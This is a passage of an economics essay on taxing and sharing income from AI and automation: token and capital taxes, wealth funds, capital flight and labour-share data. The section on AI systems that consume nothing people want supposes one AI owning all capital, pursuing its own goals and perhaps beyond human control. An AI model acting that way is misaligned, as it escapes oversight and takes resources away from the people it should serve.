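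*Position* (2026) favours token taxes, arguing that they are easy to audit and less likely to hold back innovation than taxes on computing or company profits. The critic Dave Friedman replies, in Wossnig's summary, that AI companies decide what counts as a token and could report fewer tokens for the same work. The price of a token has also fallen about 200-fold a year, so a fixed tax per token could soon exceed the price.

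For Korinek and Lockwood, what matters is who uses the machine. A tax on a household's cleaning robot is a consumption tax, but a tax on the same robot in a factory is a capital tax and slows growth. (The automation tax of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas is meant to discourage layoffs, so it would have no purpose once nobody worked.)

Where the owners live also affects how much tax a government can collect. Wossnig simulates a country like the United Kingdom that pays about an eighth of its output in licence fees for foreign AI. Local firms deduct the fees as a cost, so corporation tax collects little of this money.

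| Policy | Revenue, share of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|---|
| No new tax | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI sales | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

The robot tax is easy to collect because the robots are in the country, but competition keeps their profits low. The lasting profit comes from the models, and their licence fees go abroad wherever the computers that run them are located, so moving the computers makes no difference in the long run.

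Wossnig assumed the size of the fees, but the taxes rank in the same order when the size changes. The ownership figures are probably too high, because foreign companies in this version of the model can spend the fees they receive only on the country's assets, not on its goods. The 30 percent tax is higher than most tax treaties allow.

If a country owns its AI, however, the licence fees stay in the country and make domestic owners richer, whom the government can tax on their wealth. Britain and the United States might therefore need nearly opposite policies.

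### Taxing AI systems that consume nothing people want

Consumption taxes work best when owners eventually spend their money on themselves. If AI systems or companies reinvested all their income, or spent it on purposes of their own, these taxes would raise almost nothing.

Korinek and Lockwood model an extreme case in which a single AI system owns all the capital. The AI spends some of its output on its own goals and reinvests the rest, and the government can't tax what it spends. People live entirely on a tax on the AI's capital, so the government has to decide how much of that capital to take each year and how much to leave to grow.

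In the simplest version of the model, the best annual tax rate on the AI's capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent a year. If the capital would grow from 100 to 120 in a year, the tax takes 4.8 and leaves 115.2, so growth falls from 20 percent to about 15 percent. If extra consumption falls in value faster as people get richer, the best rate in the same example is about 11 percent, because people who will be very rich later prefer to consume more now.

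This assumes that the AI reinvests the same fraction of what it has left after tax, whatever the tax rate. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why an AI beyond human control would let people tax it at all. If people are still in control, he worries less than Korinek and Lockwood about slowing growth, because there would already be plenty of everything. He also thinks taxes on capital could be worthwhile despite their drawbacks, because they persuade people that the economic system is legitimate.

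### Cash or shares

A basic income pays everyone the same amount. A negative income tax pays the full amount only to people with no other income and reduces it as their income rises. If the full amount and the tax rate are the same, a person ends up with the same income under either scheme. Suppose the full amount is 50 and the tax rate is 50 percent. A woman whose property earns 20 ends up with 60 under both. Under a basic income she receives 50 and pays 10 in tax, and under a negative income tax she receives 40.

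In the interview with Patel, Imas notes that cash from a negative income tax would protect people from the day the tax became law, whereas shares might take years to pay enough.

Weinzierl doubts that a basic income alone would help people through the loss of their work. He would pay them for activities, including meaningful work that is unpaid today. Korinek and Lockwood reply that requiring activity in return for payment improves welfare only if work has benefits people don't take into account, such as friendships, political stability or structure to the day. Otherwise people are better off choosing for themselves what to do.

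Cash payments do little to spread ownership, because people without property spend most of what they get. In Wossnig's simulation, an income tax that funds a basic income lowers the Gini coefficient for wealth only from 0.63 to 0.58, while a 2 percent wealth tax lowers it to about 0.15. Part of that difference arises because the model's wealth tax transfers shares directly to the state without affecting their price, which would be hard to do in reality. When the simulated government promises a basic income but taxes incomes at only 15 percent, its debt grows without limit.

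Giving everyone shares, often called universal basic capital, makes people owners from the start, but equal holdings don't stay equal. The two savers began with the same wealth, and one still ended up with 95 percent of the total. To prevent this, a government would have to hand out new shares regularly or stop people from selling the ones they have.

The government would also have to choose which shares to give people. Patel asks what would happen if everyone held shares in Anthropic and they became worthless while some robotics company took over the economy. Trammell would decide what to tax separately from what to hand out. The government could raise money with a broad tax, perhaps on consumption, then buy shares in many companies and give them to everyone. That would avoid seizing part of one company just because it is well known.

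Alternatively, the state can keep the shares in a public fund and pay out some of the income. Future payments then depend on how much the fund reinvests. Suppose the fund owns 20 percent of all capital in the economy, capital earns 25 percent a year, and private owners reinvest 80 percent of their income. If the fund also reinvests 80 percent, it keeps its 20 percent share forever and pays people 4 percent of national income each year. If it pays out all its income, people get 20 percent of national income in the first year, but after 30 years the fund owns about a thousandth of all capital.

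The way the state acquires shares for a fund might slow growth, even though the fund itself doesn't. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz to make AI companies pay a tax in shares instead of money. A one-time tax that nobody expects works like the levy on initial wealth and distorts nothing, but if investors expect the state to repeat it, it discourages investment like any other capital tax.

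Public ownership of computing power would give people the ordinary return on computers. That could be a large income in an AK economy, but licence fees like those in Wossnig's simulation would still go to whoever owned the models.

Under the most complete form of public ownership, the state would own all the capital. Trammell and Patel point out that this need not mean central planning, because AI managers could run competing firms and respond to prices while the state shared out the profits. Full state ownership would end inequality of wealth, but everyone would depend on the state.

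### Plans from governments and AI companies in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump said he was open to the government owning part of the leading AI companies and sharing the gains with the public, according to *美国版“AI全民红利”？*, a Chinese news report by 鲍 that cites Bloomberg. OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund in April, and an official in South Korea had suggested a "citizens' dividend" from AI profits.

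Senator Bernie Sanders went much further and proposed a 50 percent public stake in large AI companies (Hale, 2026, *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us*). In July, Tilo reported that most Americans supported making AI firms hand over half their stock (2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*).

Sanders's fund would be worth $7 trillion, according to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), an essay that opposes the fund. That is about $20,000 for each American. If the fund paid out 5 percent a year, everyone would get about $1,000, a useful supplement to a wage but far too little to replace one. It could replace wages only if the companies came to earn a much larger share of the country's income.

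In October, Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a new fund, subject to shareholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Its board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might donate to charities or pay certain groups of people directly. *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also exploring ways to share its profits.

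Elon Musk urged Anthropic to give the shares to the public and promised every American child one share of SpaceX stock. Anthropic did not say whether it would do so, according to Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin (2026) in *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans*. Marketplace cautions in *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that Anthropic's and Musk's plans may both be less generous than they look.

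A child who received a SpaceX share would own it, although one share in one company is a very small version of universal basic capital. Anthropic's fund could become much larger, but Anthropic owns all of it, so nobody outside the company has a right to the money.

Public stakes in AI companies could also weaken the government's control over them. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that the companies may want such a fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. A government that pays its citizens out of AI profits would lose money if it restrained the companies. David Sacks, the former White House head of AI policy, fears instead that ownership would give the state too much power and lead to mass surveillance.

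Choosing a fund's assets is harder for countries that import AI. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British MP Liam Byrne proposes a National AI Dividend Fund. Wossnig's results suggest that a fund holding only British data centres would miss most of the lasting profit, so it would also need shares in the foreign companies that own the models.

### Capital that moves to another country

People care more about where they live than about where their capital is, so investors can easily avoid a tax by investing somewhere else. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make this much easier.

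Owners rarely need to move existing machines, because they can build new ones elsewhere. Suppose two countries start with equal amounts of capital, the first raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the second. If owners earn a return of 5 percent a year and reinvest it all, the second country will have twice as much capital as the first after about eight years. If they earn 25 percent, this takes less than two years. Robot factories could also go to places without skilled workers, and perhaps to the open ocean or outer space, where no country could tax them.

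Today large countries can put pressure on tax havens. In 2010 the United States made Switzerland give up its banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America. A haven can't grow large enough to resist such pressure while its production depends on how many workers it has. Under full automation, a country that attracted enough capital might outgrow all the others combined, and sanctions would no longer deter it. Trammell and Patel therefore think that establishing a global tax on capital may one day be the world's most pressing problem, and they have only a faint hope that AI will help governments agree on one and enforce it.

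Taxes on land and consumption would be easier to keep than a capital tax if countries failed to cooperate, because land can't move and a consumption tax is collected where people live rather than where the machines are. Neither tax would stop wealth from concentrating.

### Whether governments would keep paying

Even a government that could collect the money might not want to share it. The essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI to oil. A government funded by oil doesn't need its citizens to work or pay taxes, and often neglects them. Drago and Laine argue that AI could put every government in that position.

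Imas similarly worries that people living on a basic income would depend on whoever is in power, while today they can at least sell their labour. He thinks ownership is safer because shareholders have property rights. Patel objects that any redistribution depends on the government. A government could take shares too, though taking property from millions of people is usually harder than cutting a payment.

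Ben Garfinkel argued that democracy spread because factories gave workers economic power, and that it could disappear when workers lose that power. Trammell and Patel, responding to him, think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their income to encourage hard work, and because voters find inherited wealth less fair than high wages.

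Trammell and Patel also doubt that power comes only from being needed. People who can't produce anything useful may still be able to do great damage, for instance with engineered viruses, and that might be enough to get them a say. Trammell and Patel hope societies can find a less dangerous way to keep power widely shared. They compare this to going to the gym, which people took up to stay fit when physical work disappeared.

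A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objects in a comment on their essay that viruses kill people, not machines. The more a state relied on machines, the less the threat of a virus would deter it. If the threat did work, the state would have a reason to control its population more tightly or reduce it.

This objection is convincing, because a threat that mainly endangers other citizens gives people very little power over a government that needs none of its citizens. Their best chance may be to establish their claims while governments still need their work and taxes. Norway, for example, was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and its citizens could insist on sharing the revenue. Korinek and Lockwood also recommend building up public funds and broad ownership early, though mainly as insurance, since the shares would pay most if AI replaced wages.

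## What present data say about the conditions these models need

Whether people will need that insurance soon depends on how closely today's economy resembles the ones in the models. Economists can already measure several of the conditions the models need. None has reached the value it would have under full automation, although American workers' share of income is the lowest on record.

### How easily machines replace workers

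The first of Nordhaus's six signs was an elasticity of substitution above 1, but most estimates are lower. Trammell and Patel cite *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), which reviews 2,419 estimates and puts the long-run elasticity for the American economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Most industries are close to that range. The estimates differ mainly because the studies treat technical progress differently. When machines and wages both increase, an economist has to decide how much of the wage rise came from having more machines and how much from better technology.

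The true figure may be lower still. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, which average 0.9. They attribute the high average partly to publication bias, where some results are more likely to be published than others, and partly to weaknesses in method, such as relying on comparisons between countries. After correcting for these problems, they find an average of 0.3.

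The next table applies these estimates to an economy where workers initially receive 60 percent of income and machines per worker quadruple while technology stays the same.

| Source of the estimate | Elasticity | Labour share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues, corrected | 0.3 | 97% |
| Knoblach and colleagues, low end | 0.45 | 89% |
| Knoblach and colleagues, high end | 0.87 | 65% |
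| Hubmer | 1.35 | 51% |

Only Hubmer's estimate implies that owners would gain income share by adding machines.

Trammell and Patel give two indirect reasons to believe the lower estimates. The first is that inventors have mostly tried to save labour. If machines could easily replace workers, inventors would concentrate on getting more out of capital. In an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 robots that did the same work, for example, making the robots 1 percent better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent better. The second reason is that growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries. If machines could easily replace workers, each technical advance would permanently raise the growth rate, as it does in an AK economy.

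All this evidence comes from a time when machines could do only some of the work. An economist studying telephone exchanges in 1910 would have correctly found that switchboards were a very poor substitute for operators, because each board needed one. But that finding would not have helped predict what automatic exchanges would do. Similarly, in the task model, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor can be 0.5 when machines can do 99 percent of tasks and infinite once they can also do the last 1 percent.

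An elasticity above 1 in industries that use AI heavily would be an early sign of this change. It would not be conclusive because, as Trammell and Patel point out, the first doubling of capital might barely lower its return while later doublings lower it a lot. A return on capital that stayed level through several doublings of machines per worker would be stronger evidence.

### The record low in the labour share

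If the elasticity is below 1, adding machines should by itself have raised the labour share. Yet the labour share in American businesses outside farming fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to 53.7 percent in early 2026 (official figures cited in Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). By the third quarter of 2026 it was 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

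A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, was lower, at 49.6 percent in the same quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). It covers the whole economy, including housing, but leaves out what the self-employed earn from their work. If the share stays below half, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which it has been that low.

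The labour share recovered from earlier falls in the late 1980s and late 1990s, but after falling in the early 2000s it settled at about 57 percent instead of 64 (Conversable Economist, 2024).

Some economists think most of this decline comes from the way statisticians count research. Equitable Growth's *Intellectual property and the decline of the U.S. labor share* explains that the United States used to treat research spending as a running cost but reclassified it as investment in 2013. Suppose a company sells goods for 100, pays 60 in wages, including 10 to its researchers, and keeps 40. Under the old rule, workers receive 60 percent of its output. The new rule also counts the research as output worth 10, which raises total output to 110, and treats that extra 10 as capital income. Wages are still 60, so the labour share falls to about 55 percent.

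Koh, Santaeulàlia‐Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, found that this treatment explains the entire decline in the American labour share over 90 years. In a passage that Marginal Revolution (2019) quotes, they also question the assumption that all income from research belongs to capital. In the interview with Patel, Imas cites similar research in which the labour share has never fallen if the accounting method is held constant.

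Barkai, Nallareddy and Ogneva (2025), in *Capitalization of Intellectual Property Products Does Not Explain the Decline*, used the same data and found the opposite: labor's share of income fell clearly in recent decades whether or not research counts as investment. Koh and colleagues had fitted one straight line to the data from 1929 to 2018. This makes a recent fall look like a slow 90-year decline, which matches the slow growth of research spending.

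Barkai and colleagues have the better argument, and the drop since 2000 is now too large for the accounting rule to explain. If wages had not changed, extra research would have had to add 21 percent to measured output to lower the share from 63.9 to 52.7 percent, far more than firms invest in research and software. A different problem affects part of the earlier decline, because statisticians have to guess how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work. Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share* cites an estimate that their method accounts for a third of the apparent fall.

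Even a real fall in labour's share of income need not come from automation. Conversable Economist (2018) quotes research which found that technology explained about half of the worldwide decline. Capital's share of income, excluding pure profit, did not rise as it would have if machines replacing workers explained the whole decline. Higher mark-ups and profits also played an important part. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, American non-financial corporations' profit per unit of output rose by 18.7 percent, while their labour cost per unit fell by 0.8 percent.

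Evidence on labor's share of income in other countries is mixed. In 2019 Cette, Koehl and Philippon corrected for self-employment, housing income and the choice of start and end dates. They found no general decline in advanced economies, which made the American fall after 2000 a puzzle, according to Marginal Revolution's *The labor share is not in general falling* (2019). Karabarbounis used more recent data in *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (2024) and found a continuing decline in the United States, other countries and various industries.

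Under full automation, the labour share would be close to zero, apart from pay for any human-intrinsic work. The speed of its fall would be informative long before then. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the share drops by 15 percentage points by 2030, or 3 to 4 points a year. The American share fell by about 1 point between the first and third quarters of 2026, roughly half that pace. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has since cut its estimate of second-quarter pay growth by a percentage point.

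### Human work in the supply chain

An economy's labour share could fall a long way without any product becoming fully automated. To measure the human work in a product, economists also have to count the work done by its suppliers.

Suppose a chip factory sells its output for 100. It pays 50 to suppliers and 10 in wages, and its owners keep 40. Capital receives 40 of the 50 left after paying suppliers, or 80 percent. But if the suppliers and their own suppliers pay 35 of their 50 in wages, workers along the whole chain receive 45, and capital's share of the final price is only 55 percent.

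Capital's actual share in American computers and electronics has been stable at about 50 percent, according to Trammell in the interview. That share includes profits and patent income, so not all of it is payment for machines.

The capital share of a supply chain could stay near 50 percent for decades of rapid automation and then rise suddenly, so a share of half does not mean machines can do half the tasks. In an earlier example, workers still received half of income when machines did 99 percent of tasks, but only about a hundredth of 1 percent once machines did the rest.

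A high capital share can also mislead, because it can have causes other than automation. Hubmer estimates that workers receive 17 percent of what households spend on housing, and the other 83 percent goes to capital and land. Their share is high because a house provides shelter for decades after it is built.

The signal of full automation would be a capital share approaching 100 percent in a product that used to take a lot of human work. Robots, chips and electricity matter most, because machines need them to make more machines. If toy production became fully automated while robots still needed human mechanics, the number of mechanics could limit growth.

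### Whether uses for computing keep up with its supply

Owners of computers can take a growing share of income only if buyers keep finding valuable uses for the extra computing. Computing's share of the economy shrank in the past because buyers did not find such uses fast enough. Moore's law describes the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. Trammell offers what he calls a pessimistic version, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because people run out of uses for it so quickly.

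If the amount of computing doubled every ten months, as the stock of Nvidia's AI chips has been doing, it would grow 2.3-fold in a year. In an economy growing by 5 percent a year, spending on computing would then shrink as a share of the economy only if the price per unit of computing fell by more than 54 percent a year, which would be a sign of satiation.

Patel says an H100 costs more to rent than it did three years ago, which suggests that prices are far from that threshold. He thinks rents rose because smarter models can do more valuable work with the same hour of computing. But he gives no prices, and a temporary shortage of chips or electricity would also raise rents.

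Revenue is a less encouraging sign. *Workers' Share Of U.S. Income Hits 1929 Low* (Prior, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as in September and nearly 20 percent below the company's target. OpenAI has committed about $750 billion to computing, or 15 years of revenue at that rate. Nvidia's shares fell by more than 11 percent as the news came out. However, OpenAI is only one company, and its customers may have moved to rivals.

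Euro-area digital investment, a category much wider than AI, reached an estimated 3.3 percent of GDP in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Investment reflects what companies expect, so customers' spending on computing is a better test of what users will pay for.

### What employment data can detect

Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab track the mix of occupations. In a 2025 article for Brookings, they explained that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. They found that the mix stayed mostly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. Their analysis published on October 14, 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, EconoTimes reports.

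*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly data on individual workers from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to other occupations, after adjusting for other changes at each firm. Experienced workers' employment held steady. The declines were concentrated in work that AI automates rather than assists, and leaving out technology firms did not change the result.

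The timing allows for other explanations. A policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR institute reports similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain that began in 2022, when few firms can have been using generative AI.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a government household survey to look for an effect in the summer of 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase relative to either group.

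Both findings can be right. Suppose 300 of 1,000 recent graduates would normally work in exposed jobs, and 16 percent of those jobs, or 48, disappear. If 38 of the 48 people find other work, the group's unemployment rate rises by only one percentage point, which a household survey could easily miss.

Firms can also cut jobs without dismissing anyone. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5 percent. They found that firms mostly hired fewer people instead of laying workers off. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

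Some data would barely show this kind of loss. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) tracks AI-related job losses through unemployment insurance claims, which a graduate whom nobody has hired usually cannot file.

The overall labour market shows no clear warning signs. Imas says in the interview that the prime-age employment rate is higher than at any time except 2000. In November 2026 the economy lost 6,000 jobs, but unemployment fell to 4.0 percent, partly because people left the labour force.

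A stronger sign of approaching full automation would be a decline that spread from young workers to experienced ones, and from office work to physical jobs such as nursing and delivery. Even then, unemployment might stay low. Telephone exchanges gradually replaced their operators between 1920 and 1940, and Imas notes that the operators found other work at lower pay. Most of the models also have people always able to find work at some wage.

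Wages may therefore be a better warning sign than jobs, especially if they fell for years while productivity grew quickly. Current figures are mixed. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.4 percent, and hourly pay and benefits rose by 0.7 percent after inflation. But Prior reports that average hourly earnings, a narrower measure, rose by 3.0 percent in the year to November, less than prices did.
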